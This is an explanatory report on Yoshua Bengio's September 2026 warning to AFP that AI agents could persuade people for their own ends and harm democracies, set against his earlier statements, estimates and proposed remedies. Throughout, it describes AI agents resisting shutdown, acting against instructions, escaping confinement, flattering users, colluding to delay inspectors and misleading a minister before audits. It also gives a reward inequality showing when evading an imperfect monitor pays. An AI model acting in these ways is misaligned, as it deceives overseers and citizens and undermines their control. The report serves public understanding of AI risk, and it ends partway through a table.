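# Yoshua Bengio's September 2026 warning that AI agents could threaten democracies

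## What Bengio told AFP

On 15 September 2026 the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave an interview in Montreal to the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP). He warned that AI agents may learn to persuade people to act in ways that serve the AI. In its article the next day, AFP wrote that such an ability could have sweeping consequences for democracies. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on its own, such as using software or contacting people, to complete a task. For example, a program that looks up a parking fine, writes to the city to dispute it and follows up a week later is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains how to dispute the fine is not.

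Bengio, then 62, is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, Quebec's institute for AI research. In 2018 he won the Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. The Canadian bank RBC, introducing a podcast with him, credits him with helping to make deep neural networks central to computing. These are programs in which many layers of simple connected units learn from examples, and today's chatbots and agents run on them. He later turned to the technology's dangers, supervising the first International AI Safety Report, which he presented in Paris in February 2025, as The Sun Malaysia reported. That June he launched LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build advanced AI that is safe by design. In January, Fortune (2026) counted him among the most alarmed people in the AI industry, though he told the magazine that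 LawZero's research had raised his optimism "by a big margin" over the past year.

RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), which carries the full English text of the AFP article, describes the tense week in which the interview took place. Employees had recently resigned from major AI companies with warnings about threats to human life. On Monday 14 September US President Donald Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". On Wednesday Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, said she would invite the largest AI labs to talks on how to support the industry's own efforts to "pace the frontier", meaning to moderate how fast the most advanced systems develop. The same day the governments of Canada and Germany awarded LawZero CAN$300 million (US$216 million), splitting the cost between them. A photograph published with Van Dyk's *Un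 des pionniers de l'IA dit qu'il est temps de «se réveiller»* (2026) shows Bengio at a press conference in Montreal that Wednesday with Evan Solomon and Karsten Wildberger, the Canadian and German ministers responsible for digital affairs. Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* reports that by November LawZero was preparing to expand to Berlin. Bengio spoke to AFP one day before this large public grant to an organisation he had founded to deal with the risks he was describing. The timing is relevant to readers, but it is no reason to think him wrong, and he had been giving such warnings for years.

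### Quotation and paraphrase

AFP published an edited article without the reporter's questions, so it is unclear whether Bengio brought up democracy himself or answered a question about it. The article also mixes his words with AFP's, sometimes within one sentence, so the table separates them.

| Subject | Inside AFP's quotation marks | In AFP's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Control | "we're losing control", in a sentence about what companies say | Humanity is the one losing control |
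| Break-ins | "get through cybersecurity barriers and enter any company" | Autonomous action is the central threat |
| Persuasion | "persuade humans to act in ways that suit it" | AI agents may foster this ability, with possibly sweeping consequences for democracies |
| Physical work | AI "might not even need human beings anymore" | This is a longer-term prospect |
| Extinction | "one extreme could be the destruction of humanity" | This could happen once AI no longer needs people |
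| Banking | "that's still very, very serious" | A banking system shuts down |
| Public awareness | Nothing | People need to be aware of the risks ahead |

Bengio's quoted words make a weaker claim than the headline. AFP opened its article by reporting that, according to Bengio, humanity is losing control of AI. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. In the only full sentence AFP quoted on the point, Bengio said there was "a reason that companies are saying this". He was supporting other people's alarm, and he clearly shared it, since he added that people like him had expected this for a long time. But he did not say which systems had escaped control or how far. The Sun Malaysia reported that in February 2025 he still placed loss of control in the longer term.

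The claim about break-ins concerns a future ability. AFP introduced it as a warning about "a situation where" agents could enter any company, directly after mentioning that OpenAI's agents had breached the AI platform Hugging Face without authorisation in July. One breach falls far short of that, and Bengio did not tell AFP that agents could already enter any company. It is also unclear how high he ranked the danger. In the English article, autonomous action is "the central threat", but in AFP's Spanish text, which appears in eju.tv's *«Estamos perdiendo el control» de la IA* (2026), it is one of the main threats. Both are paraphrases, so neither ranking can safely be attributed to Bengio.

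AFP quoted Bengio at greater length on persuasion. He spoke of an ability "to establish an individual connection" with a person, and of conduct "not necessarily good for all of us". The danger he described is therefore a relationship between one AI and one person, closer to a confidant's influence than to a flood of political posts. AFP attributed the next clause, about democracies, to him with "he said" but put none of it in quotation marks. The idea is presumably his, though the adjective "sweeping" may well be the journalist's. The article does not explain whether the harm would come about through elections, officials whom an AI had won over, or a slow decline of public debate.

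The phrase "threaten democratic institutions" does not appear in the English article, so quoting Bengio as saying this about agents to AFP goes beyond that text. Similar wording appeared before the interview, in The Next Web's May article *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*, which mentioned his concern about "the destruction of democratic institutions", again in a journalist's paraphrase. The worry is certainly his own and is not recent. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, an essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, Bengio (2023) had already linked uncontrolled AI to the protection of democracy.

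Bengio's remark about physical work makes more sense alongside his remark about persuasion. Software running in a data centre cannot by itself carry a package, sign a contract in person or work in a laboratory. Until machines can do such work, an AI pursuing a goal in the physical world needs people's help, and persuasion is one way to get it. Once machines can do the work, the AI no longer needs those people or their consent. AFP did not spell out this connection, but Bengio drew on the same idea five days later on the Quebec talk show *Tout le monde en parle*. *Un invité de «Tout le monde en parle» tient un discours inquiétant* (Lepage-Boily, 2026) reports that he said an AI could design viruses and spread them by convincing humans to help. On this reading, persuasion matters most before robots become capable, which fits AFP's report that the physical-work claim concerns the longer term.

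### What "extreme" means

When Bengio called the destruction of humanity "an extreme", he was describing how bad it would be, not how unlikely. In the same sentence he compared it with a banking shutdown, which he called "still" very serious, and "still" makes sense there only if he was ranking the outcomes by harm. AFP wrote that he "acknowledged" this was an extreme, which could suggest he was conceding that extinction was unlikely. He gave AFP no probability or date for either outcome.

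Other outlets blurred this when they presented the article. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) introduced the AFP text with a summary in which he warns that the risks "could become extreme if not checked". That turns a remark about one possible outcome into a prediction about the general trend. BNN Bloomberg's *'We're losing control,' Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026) ran AFP's text under a page title saying he "fears robot mutiny", though neither "robot" nor "mutiny" appears in the article.

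On the television show *Tout le monde en parle*, the host mentioned a former employee of the AI company Anthropic who had said that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and asked Bengio whether the world was watching an "IA-pocalypse". Bengio hesitated, then answered "Peut-être" (perhaps), Lepage-Boily reported. He again gave no number, but added that people needed to deal with the problem and understand it better.

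AFP quoted Bengio's verdict on the banking example but paraphrased the example itself. The banking system shuts down in the English text but collapses in the Spanish one, and Bengio may have meant either. A shutdown might be a payment outage that ends within a day, while a collapse could wipe out savings and take years to repair. AFP did not report how it would happen or who would cause it, although agents able to enter any company could presumably enter a bank.

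### The language of the interview

AFP did not say which language Bengio spoke, and its published coverage does not settle the question. He works in both French and English, appeared on *Tout le monde en parle* in French, and has a website in both languages. The order of publication weakly suggests he spoke French, since Boursorama's *"On perd le contrôle", met en garde le pionnier de l'IA* (2026) went online at 18:29 Paris time, more than an hour before RTL Today posted the English article. However, news agencies often publish first in their own language, whatever language the speaker used.

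The question matters because the wording differs between versions. Le Nouvelliste's *IA : "on perd le contrôle"* (2026) ran the opening of the French text as a short item. In it, Bengio says there is a reason companies say "que ça va trop vite, on perd le contrôle" (roughly, that this is going too fast, we are losing control). The last clause lacks the "que" that would tie it to the companies, so it could be the end of their complaint or Bengio's own conclusion. The English and Spanish versions add a "that", which attributes the claim to the companies. If he spoke French, AFP's opening line may be closer to what he meant than the English quotation suggests.

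Le Nouvelliste's French item ends before the passage on democracy, so there is no French wording to compare with the English. AFP's Spanish text includes the remark about persuasion but then moves on to physical tasks without mentioning democracies. The clause that drew attention to the interview as a warning about democracy therefore appears only in AFP's English version, as a paraphrase. An editor may have cut it from the Spanish for length, but a single paraphrase is weak support for any argument that depends on the exact wording.

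### Persuasion on whose behalf

Bengio's warning is distinctive mainly because of the words "suit it", which point to self-directed persuasion, meaning persuasion by an AI toward an end that no person gave it. People already use AI for operator-directed persuasion, in which the AI persuades on behalf of the person or group that instructs it. For example, a party can instruct an agent to win over undecided voters, and a foreign government can instruct a thousand agents to pose as citizens. Persuasion would be self-directed if a city employed an agent to manage its traffic and the agent, without being asked, began to cultivate council members so that they would vote against replacing it. If anyone benefited from that, it would be the agent.

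Bengio's phrase describes an AI persuading people to act in ways that suit the AI, not the people persuaded or a hidden client. The English pronoun supports this reading because it is singular and non-human. It also disagrees in number with "AI agents" at the start of AFP's sentence, which suggests that AFP attached a quotation about "an AI" or "AI" to a subject of its own. The Spanish is more ambiguous because "les convengan a ellos" ("suit them") could grammatically refer to either the agents or the humans they persuade, though the contrast with "all of us" favours the agents.

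His other statements support this reading. Four days before the interview, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described recent incidents in which agents had "coordinated toward goals nobody had specified". He treated these as cases of misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that departs from what its developers or users intended. Eight days after the interview, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that agents had acted "against instructions". BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio warns of "catastrophic risks" of agentic AI* reports an earlier conference talk in which he speculated that AI programs trying to preserve themselves might seek influence through social media and politics. An AI could do all this without feelings or wishes in the human sense, as long as its behaviour tends steadily toward some result that the people in charge did not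 choose.

Because of this distinction, Bengio's claim needs evidence both that AI can persuade people and that it would do so for a goal of its own. An experiment in which researchers tell a chatbot to argue for a policy, then measure how many people change their minds, tests operator-directed persuasion. It can show that the ability exists, but not that an AI would use it for its own goal. An incident in which agents break into a company without orders may reveal a goal that nobody gave them, but it may not involve persuasion.

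Some cases will be hard to place in either kind. A company might tell an agent to keep customers subscribed, and the agent might discover that the surest method is to make lonely customers depend on it. By the definitions above, this is still operator-directed persuasion because a person supplied the goal, even though the company didn't choose or foresee the method and may not want it. Customers would have trouble telling which kind they were dealing with.

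## How the warning differs from his extinction warnings

Since 2023, Bengio has signed or made several public warnings that AI could cause human extinction, and his AFP interview contains another. The interview differs from the others mainly because it describes a danger that would come before extinction, in which AI agents win people over one at a time and weaken democracies while everyone is still alive and able to switch the agents off. He had expressed every part of that idea before September 2026, often alongside the danger of extinction.

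### The record before September 2026

Bengio worried about AI's effects on society before he worried about human extinction. In 2017 he helped with the Montreal Declaration for the Responsible Development of AI, an early set of ethical principles. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he recalls that he used to discuss discrimination and the concentration of expertise, money and power in a small, unrepresentative group. In an essay for Time, he dated his change of mind about extinction to January 2023, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He was less worried about the chatbot itself than about how far private laboratories had already come toward AI with general, human-like abilities.

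In March 2023, Bengio co-signed an open letter asking developers to pause work on more powerful systems. On 30 May, he, Hinton, the heads of several AI companies and hundreds of experts signed a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories did not describe how or when extinction would happen, or who would cause it.

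Bengio's earliest statement on democracy is harder to date. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, his October 2023 essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, he described the March letter as a request for time to examine risks to "democracy and humanity". By that description, he first signed a warning about democracy two months before the extinction statement, but he was summarising a letter with many signatories seven months later. The essay is a safer starting date because in it he discussed democracy at length under his own name and linked it to "rogue AIs", meaning powerful systems that carry out harmful goals whether or not anyone intended them. He may well have raised the subject in talks before then.

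Bengio continued to raise the two concerns together. The OECD's *Yoshua Bengio Warns of Uncontrollable AI Dangers* (2024), a machine-written summary of news coverage, lists AI that becomes uncontrollable, concentrates power and turns against humanity. The summary is weak evidence of Bengio's wording, but the same combination appears in his own writing.

In October 2025 he gave the *Wall Street Journal* an interview that other outlets overstated. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, quotes him as saying that machines much smarter than people, with "their own preservation goals", would be like a competitor to humanity. He meant that such systems would try to keep the goals they have, and he cited experiments in which an AI, forced to choose, might let a person die to do so. Fortune published a version of this story on 1 October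 2025 and ran it again on 12 May 2026 under a headline that put the risk of extinction within ten years. The Next Web also used "within a decade" in its headline that month. In the Fortune article itself, however, Bengio predicts that major risks could start to appear in five to ten years, or possibly sooner, and gives no date for extinction. Readers who first saw the story in May could easily have mistaken a seven-month-old remark for a new one.

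In one sentence of that interview, Bengio named both catastrophic events "like extinction" and less radical ones "like destroying our democracies". The Next Web's phrase "the destruction of democratic institutions" probably comes from this sentence. Quiroz-Gutierrez also paraphrases Bengio as saying that advanced models could persuade and even manipulate people to achieve their goals. Bengio had therefore raised both persuasion and harm to democracies in an extinction warning eleven months before the AFP warning, but he did not yet present persuasion as the way a democracy would be harmed.

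Bengio had also written earlier about the "individual connection" he described to AFP. His December 2025 essay in Time, *We're Not Ready for AI's Risks*, deals in part with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users, and with the emotional attachments that can follow. He noted that many users felt they had lost a friend when OpenAI moved from GPT-4o to the less warm GPT-5. At that time he treated such attachment as a danger to mental health. In his remark to AFP, he extended the concern to politics, since a person who trusts an AI like a friend may also take its advice on how to vote.

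### Persuasion and power in June 2026

Two interviews from June 2026 come closest to what he told AFP. On 4 June he told Bloomberg that studies showed AI becoming better than people at changing minds. In *Yoshua Bengio on AI persuasion*, a transcribed extract, he asked listeners to imagine this applied to political opinions, which he called "shaking the foundations of what democracy rests in". He did not say who would apply it, though the word "apply" suggests a person directing the persuasion. But in the longer transcript, *AI Scientist Bengio* (2026), he moves between human and machine culprits from one sentence to the next. He said that people in power could use AI to create a dictatorship, and that nobody knows how to make sure that AIs will not use the same power "against us".

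Ten days later the Italian broadcaster RAI showed an interview in which he separated the dangers more carefully. The first was loss of control, which could go as far as a machine eliminating people because they might shut it down. The second was governments using AI to dominate society and "hollow out democracy", which he called "perhaps less extreme, but much more likely". The third was misuse by terrorists, cults or disturbed individuals. These quotations come from the transcript *AI: Evolution Out of Control?* (2026). In *Yoshua Bengio: "AI Can Destroy Democracy"* (2026), a shorter transcript of the same broadcast, he mentions governments and democracy but does not compare the likelihoods. RAI's description of the video supports the longer version, because it quotes him as most worried about AI in the hands of "increasingly powerful governments that could destroy democracies".

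When Bengio used the phrase "much more likely" to RAI, he was describing power concentration, in which a few people gain economic, political or military power by controlling advanced AI. The harm in that case comes from people using an AI that obeys them. He said that solving the control problem would make this danger worse, because a highly controllable AI would help those in power to control everyone else. The AFP warning is about an AI that persuades people for its own ends, so the RAI remark does not support it. He has not said whether he thinks the danger he described to AFP is more or less likely than extinction.

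### The statements of autumn 2026

Six days before the AFP interview, Bengio (2026) called the recent cybersecurity incidents "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI" in his Time essay *AI Is at a Turning Point*.

Four days after the interview, CTV News published *Time for people, governments to 'wake up' to AI existential threat* (Van Dyk, 2026), which puts only the words "wake up" in quotation marks. The French translation for the Quebec outlet Noovo quotes Bengio more fully, as saying that companies now build AIs that have their own goals, contrary to what their developers intended, and that these AIs can escape the confinement in which people have placed them. "Existential" appears in the CTV report's headline and opening paragraph, but it is the reporter's word and cannot be used as a quotation from Bengio that week. The report also mentions people who say AI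 could end humanity, but attributes this to unnamed figures in the industry. The word "existential" does not badly misrepresent Bengio, since he had told RAI that "the existence of humanity within a few decades" was at stake.

On 23 September Bengio addressed the UN Security Council without using the word "extinction" or the word "democracy". He listed catastrophic misuse, power concentration and loss of control, the same three dangers he had described to RAI, and did not mention persuasion. He did, however, invoke a democratic principle when he objected that a small group in a handful of countries was making the decisions about AI, and said that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all".

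On 8 October, the newsletter Transformer published Bengio's open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), in which he asked the researchers who build the systems whether they wanted to be part of an effort that "may be pushing humanity towards the brink". On 24 November, CBS News published *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, whose headline quotes another interview with him.

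For the Time essay and the CBS interview, the table below records only the headline claim.

| Statement | Outcome | Cause | Who does the harm | Time horizon | Stated probability | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Human extinction | AI, with no mechanism given | Not specified | None | None | Treat the risk as a global priority |
| October 2025 interview, in Quiroz-Gutierrez | Extinction, or destroyed democracies | Very capable machines with preservation goals | AI | Major risks in 5 to 10 years or sooner | None, but 1% would be too much | Independent checks on companies' safety methods |
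| Bengio in Time, 9 September 2026 | Loss of control | Seen in recent cybersecurity incidents | AI | Already in preview | – | – |
| AFP interview, 15 September 2026, in RTL Today | Damage to democracies, a banking shutdown or, at the extreme, extinction | Agents that persuade people or break into companies | AI agents | None for persuasion; longer term for extinction | None | Institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards |
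| Bengio at the UN, 23 September 2026 | Large-scale harm | Misuse, power concentration and loss of control | Terrorists, a powerful few, or AI | "Real and imminent" | None | Licensing, liability insurance and incident reporting |
| Bengio's open letter, 8 October 2026 | Catastrophe | A race to build systems nobody can control | AI agents, and the companies racing to build them | Probably before enough regulation arrives | None, but no level is acceptable | Researchers who put safety first should leave the leading companies |
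| CBS News interview, 24 November 2026 | "Huge dangers" | A race | – | – | – | – |

### His estimates

Bengio gave his clearest number in July 2023, when he told the Australian radio programme *Background Briefing* that he had arrived at "around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic". He started from a 50 per cent chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a more than 50 per cent chance that AI, or people using it, would turn the technology against humanity at scale. He put the chance of holding off such attacks at "maybe 50 per cent". A list of such estimates reproduced by PrivacyTools includes the first two figures in a footnote.

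If the second input were 50 per cent, the product would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. To reach 20 per cent, the second input has to be about 80 per cent, since 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. That fits "more than 50 per cent", but it would mean he thought an attempt to turn human-level AI against humanity was very likely, though perhaps he was only rounding up generously. Either way, the figure is not an estimate of extinction, because it includes attacks by people as well as by AI, and a catastrophe can leave survivors.

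Since then he has tended to say how much risk is acceptable instead of estimating the risk. In October 2025 he said of catastrophic events that "even if there was only a 1% chance it could happen, it's not acceptable". A year later, in the open letter, he wrote that no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable. This reasoning is sound for extinction, where a small chance can outweigh large benefits because nobody would be left to repair the mistake.

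Bengio applied the 1 per cent rule to democracies in the same sentence, but it is less convincing there. Every democracy already accepts some risk of a tainted election because courts can order a new vote and voters can remove a government. A 1 per cent chance of one manipulated election justifies better safeguards, but hardly a halt to a technology. The rule is convincing for democracies only if the damage would be permanent. Bengio did not tell AFP how likely the harm is or how long it would last, and readers need to know both to judge his warning.

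### Did he change his mind?

In January 2026, eight months before the warning, Bengio told Fortune that he was more optimistic. *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) makes clear that his optimism was about building AI without hidden goals, which he was "very confident" was possible. Three years earlier, he had felt "desperate" because he had no notion of how anyone could fix the problem. Someone who had read only the AFP article might also conclude from the word "extreme" that he had softened.

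Bengio could be confident that a solution exists and still grow more afraid that companies will not adopt it in time. In the October letter, he said he had "never been more confident" of a path to AI that stays under human control, but he did not expect sufficient regulation in time. He had also not ruled out an "IA-pocalypse" on *Tout le monde en parle* in September. Showing that his view had softened would require a later estimate below 20 per cent, and he gave none to AFP or the Security Council.

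The idea that he changes emphasis with his audience has better support. China and Russia are permanent members of the Security Council, so a speaker who wanted every government there to cooperate had good reason to talk about concentrated power and leave out democracy. With laboratory researchers, he appealed to conscience and spoke of his own regrets. But he has also discussed extinction with the *Wall Street Journal* and RAI, which both address general audiences, and written about democracy for the specialist readers of the *Journal of Democracy*. The emphasis in the AFP article also partly reflects AFP's own choices.

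From the record, Bengio appears to have worried about both extinction and threats to democracy since 2023. In an introduction to his podcast interview with Bengio, the journalist Garrison Lovely presents him as a counterexample to the idea that people who fear extinction neglect present harms, and reports Bengio's view that people don't have to choose between the two concerns. Bengio admits in the open letter, however, that for a long time he minimised colleagues' arguments and told himself that catastrophic risks, if real, were remote.

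Bengio has also named different threats to democracy: rogue AIs in the 2023 essay, governments in the RAI interview, and AI agents in the AFP interview. In the September warning, he returned to his 2023 position on this point, now with incidents to cite. He told CTV that the summer's events had clearly shown what most people had taken for science fiction.

### Where the two dangers part

Both warnings start with agents that pursue goals nobody set. In a World Economic Forum podcast, Bengio described how this could lead to loss of control. People will want to shut down old systems and replace them with better ones. An AI that understood this might try to avoid being shut down, and if it could copy itself onto many computers, "we could not just pull the plug".

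Bengio's account of the actual incidents is more modest than the phrase "their own goals" suggests. He told CTV that the agents were supposed to solve a particular task, and that to accomplish it they were prepared to sacrifice other aims, such as behaving well and staying in confinement. By that description, people set the main goal, and the agents dropped the limits meant to go with it. An AI might therefore mislead a voter or an official without any secret ambition, because an ordinary task goes better when that person believes something false.

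For extinction to follow, the AI would then have to stay out of human control, acquire the means to kill on an enormous scale and, if it was to outlast the people who maintain its hardware, manage without them. A democracy can be harmed much earlier. Suppose a ministry uses an agent to run its benefits system. The agent works best without interruptions, and it learns to give the minister reassuring summaries whenever an audit is due. It has not escaped, and anyone in the building could switch it off, but the minister now makes decisions based on the information it selects for her. If legislators rely on similar agents, elected officials keep the formal power to correct the system but lose the knowledge they need to use that power.

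Such damage may be reversible. A new minister can order the audit, a parliament can repeal a law and a court can annul an election. But some harms short of extinction could be permanent. Bengio told RAI that losing control of humanity's destiny would be "equally grave" even if everyone survived, and asked viewers to imagine Hitler or Stalin with AI able to monitor every citizen. Such a regime might never face a free vote again. Persuasion could also lead to the larger danger, if an AI convinced the people responsible for it that they had no reason to shut it down. Reversing democratic harm depends largely on enough people still being able to find out what has happened and act on it.

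### Remedies for two kinds of harm

Bengio proposed different remedies to AFP and to the Security Council. RTL Today reports that he called for AI's power to be "governed through institutions, treaties, and democratic safeguards" and said society needs time to put these in place. He did not tell AFP what a democratic safeguard would be. He also stressed that all firms, especially the American ones that dominate the industry, must comply with future restrictions.

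Bengio's UN proposals were more concrete. He wanted governments to license frontier AI, the most advanced systems, as they license medicines, aircraft and nuclear power. A developer would have to show independent experts that a system was safe before training or releasing it. Companies would carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a financial reason to check them, and would monitor and report every security incident under a common definition.

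These measures suit a banking shutdown better than a manipulated electorate. A shutdown is obvious, and banks and customers can add up their losses and claim them. If an AI gradually turned a million people against a policy, nobody could put a figure on their loss, and many would insist that they had made up their own minds. An insurer could not easily price that risk, and the company would have nothing to report under a definition built around security breaches. Licensing could help if examiners tested whether a system manipulates people, but Bengio did not include this in his speech.

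His technical proposal deals with persuasion more directly. Goldman describes "Scientist AI", the system LawZero is trying to build, as a model that would be trained to answer truthfully, have no goals of its own, and not try to persuade, flatter or please. It could also act as an independent check on more powerful agents. If it worked, it would remove an AI's reason to persuade people in pursuit of its own goals. It would do less about power concentration. Bengio acknowledged to Fortune that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons" and become "a tool of domination". The board he appointed, which includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is supposed to help prevent that.

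Bengio had suggested a simpler remedy to RAI, public awareness. He argued that governments acted within weeks at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic once people understood that they were in danger. By October he was asking researchers to leave the leading companies, and wrote that LawZero and groups like it lacked "people like you". He founded LawZero, which would like to hire some of these researchers, so he has an interest in whether they leave.

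### The nuclear comparison

AFP opened its article by saying that Bengio wanted guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls. Bengio was quoted making a looser comparison, calling AI "an international challenge, a bit like nuclear weapons are an international challenge". The comparison holds in the sense that one country's precautions cannot protect it from a system built elsewhere. He had made this point to Bloomberg in June with the example of a model designed in one country and used by someone in a second to attack a third.

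The nuclear comparison fits less well in other respects, and Bengio raised one of them himself. When the Bloomberg interviewer asked whether AI powers might deter one another as nuclear powers do, he said money was a big difference. The transcript in *AI Scientist Bengio* quotes him as saying there is just as much to earn from nuclear weapons as from AI, but a "not" has almost certainly dropped out, because he went on to say that the incentives now push companies to go faster and neglect safety. Companies building AI lose sales with every month of delay, whereas the governments that built the bomb had no consumer market for it.

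Deterrence also depends on weapons being used only when someone gives the order. An agent that acts against instructions makes a poor threat and could start the conflict its owner hoped to avoid. The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest for persuasion. Inspectors can count warheads, but the same AI model may help one person with a tax form and mislead another about an election, and no inspector could tell the two uses apart from outside the data centre. At the UN, Bengio instead compared AI with nuclear energy, medicine and aviation. These are useful, licensed civilian products, and probably the better guide to a technology that most governments want to keep.

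The history of arms control is also discouraging. In the open letter, Bengio recalled that in 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the UN with a US plan to place the atomic bomb under international control. The plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the arms race first. Bengio used the episode to urge a different choice this time, but it also shows that a treaty can fail even when everyone involved understands the danger.

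### The response so far

Some of the response came from the industry. AFP reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to create a standards body, and on 18 September more than 100 people, several of them prominent in AI, signed an open letter asking companies to bring in independent evaluators. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, gave speeches at the Security Council that Bengio described as very similar to his own. But he wrote in October that they had often spoken about the risk "and yet have not done enough to address it".

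Governments have so far agreed on few binding rules. On 9 November six countries, among them France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The alerts resemble the incident reporting Bengio had asked for, but the testing is much weaker than a licence, since a company can presumably skip a test it judges inappropriate. The signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Bengio had told Bloomberg in June that international coordination would probably have to begin with the US and China.

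On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further and asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks by late 2027, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Bengio had made a similar request to the Security Council two months earlier. Guterres cannot impose such a framework, and the governments whose companies build the most powerful systems would have to agree to it.

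## The theoretical case that agents endanger democracy

Bengio gives the reasoning behind his warning in a blog post of 11 September 2026. He offers a set of hypotheses about why AI agents misbehave, and expects that the misbehaviour could grow more severe as the systems become more capable. Even if all the hypotheses are right, they explain only how an agent might come to act against people's wishes. Showing that this would damage democracy requires further premises, and some arguments for democratic harm do not involve a misbehaving AI.

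### From imitation to instrumental goals

Bengio begins with how companies train the models that run today's agents. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate what humans write, along with related images and videos. People wrote that text while pursuing their own goals, so the patterns the model learns reflect those goals. A model that has imitated millions of sales pitches, negotiations and campaign speeches has presumably learned a good deal about how people persuade each other before anyone trains it for a particular job.

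The second stage is reinforcement learning, trial-and-error training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Companies use it in three ways. They reward a model for solving problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and it learns to produce a private chain of reasoning before it answers. In agentic training, they reward it for completing tasks in the outside world by using software or dealing with people. In alignment training, they reward it for behaviour that human raters approve of, or that another AI system predicts they would.

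The rewards adjust the model only during training, but afterwards it keeps behaving as if they were still coming. Bengio calls such a system goal-seeking because it computes the effects of actions and selects those that lead toward its goals. He uses "seek" as shorthand for a mechanism, as when people speak of a plant seeking sunlight. A larger model trained for longer is better at finding actions that work. He therefore suggests predicting what more capable agents will do by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do.

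A rational goal-seeker would pursue instrumental goals, which are useful for reaching almost any other goal. Bengio's examples are staying in operation, learning about the world and gaining control over it. He said on the World Economic Forum podcast that getting from A to B takes intermediate steps, and people cannot check every step an agent chooses. Suppose a port authority tells an agent to reduce delays. The agent will do better with a larger budget and less interference from the harbour board, so influence over the board's members is useful to it even though nobody mentioned them. Carlsmith (2021) had already argued in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that agents much more intelligent than people would plausibly have such incentives to seek power over humans if their objectives were flawed. Bengio adds that imitating human writing may strengthen the tendency, since self-preservation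 and control over one's circumstances are common themes in it.

The last step in his argument is that agents with overlapping goals have a reason to communicate and work together, even if nobody told them to. Suppose five banks each use an agent, and the same government inspection would interrupt all five agents' tasks. Every agent would benefit from a joint effort to delay the inspectors. This step is weaker than the earlier ones because agents that have a reason to cooperate may still fail to do so. They might misread each other's signals or compete for something that only one of them can have.

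### When breaking a rule pays

The argument can be made more precise by looking at what a training process rewards. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, considers an agent that earns a reward for accomplishing a mission and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it violating a safety rule. In a simplified version, the agent keeps its reward even if the monitor catches it. Let R be the reward, P the penalty and d the chance of detection, and suppose that breaking the rule raises the chance of success from s to v. Breaking the rule then earns more on average whenever

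(v − s) × R > d × P

In an invented example, the reward is 10, the penalty is 20, and a violation raises the chance of success from 40 to 90 per cent. The left side is then 5, so breaking the rule increases the agent's expected reward, net of penalties, as long as the monitor catches fewer than one violation in four, and training favours violations. More training may also make the agent better at evading the monitor, which lowers d and weakens the rule further.

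Alignment training may not solve this. An agent that can tell alignment training from task training can learn to follow the rules only in the former. It could then explain a safety rule correctly when asked but break it during a task.

Manipulation is probably harder for the monitor to detect than break-ins. Unauthorised access to a server usually leaves a record, but a summary that misleads a minister by leaving something out may look like any other summary. If so, d, the probability of detection, is lower for manipulation, and a penalty of the same size deters it less. This is still an argument about incentives, and an agent may never try the behaviour that would earn the most reward during training.

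### How approval can teach flattery

Alignment training is supposed to make models behave well, but it can also teach them to please people. Raters score the models' answers, and Bengio points out that answers that tell people what they want to hear often score better than true ones. If a rater believes her business plan is brilliant, an answer that agrees may score higher than one that points out a flaw. Over many such comparisons, training makes the model more likely to agree, even if nobody intends it.

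The problem is hard to correct because most conversations have no correct answer to check a response against. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues including Bengio, argues that training on human feedback therefore rewards answers that seem helpful over answers that correct the user. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, but the paper argues that this helped only partly because the incentives in training remained.

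Flattery becomes manipulation when a model uses the approval it earns to get something else. Agentic training could encourage this, since it rewards a model for finishing tasks that may depend on other people's decisions. Combined with training that rewards flattery, it could produce an agent that is good at winning trust and can use that trust to finish its tasks. Flattery mostly confirms what a person already believes, so it is a poor way to change someone's vote, but it would work better for getting an official to stop asking questions.

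### Four routes to democratic harm

A capable agent could damage a democracy in several ways. The table shows whether each one requires a misaligned AI or a malicious operator, and which of its premises is most open to doubt.

| Route | Misaligned AI? | Malicious operator? | Most doubtful premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion weakens independent judgement | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Assistants replace sources that show people disagreement |
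| A few people gain extreme power | No | Yes, in the severe form | Nobody else has AI good enough to resist them |
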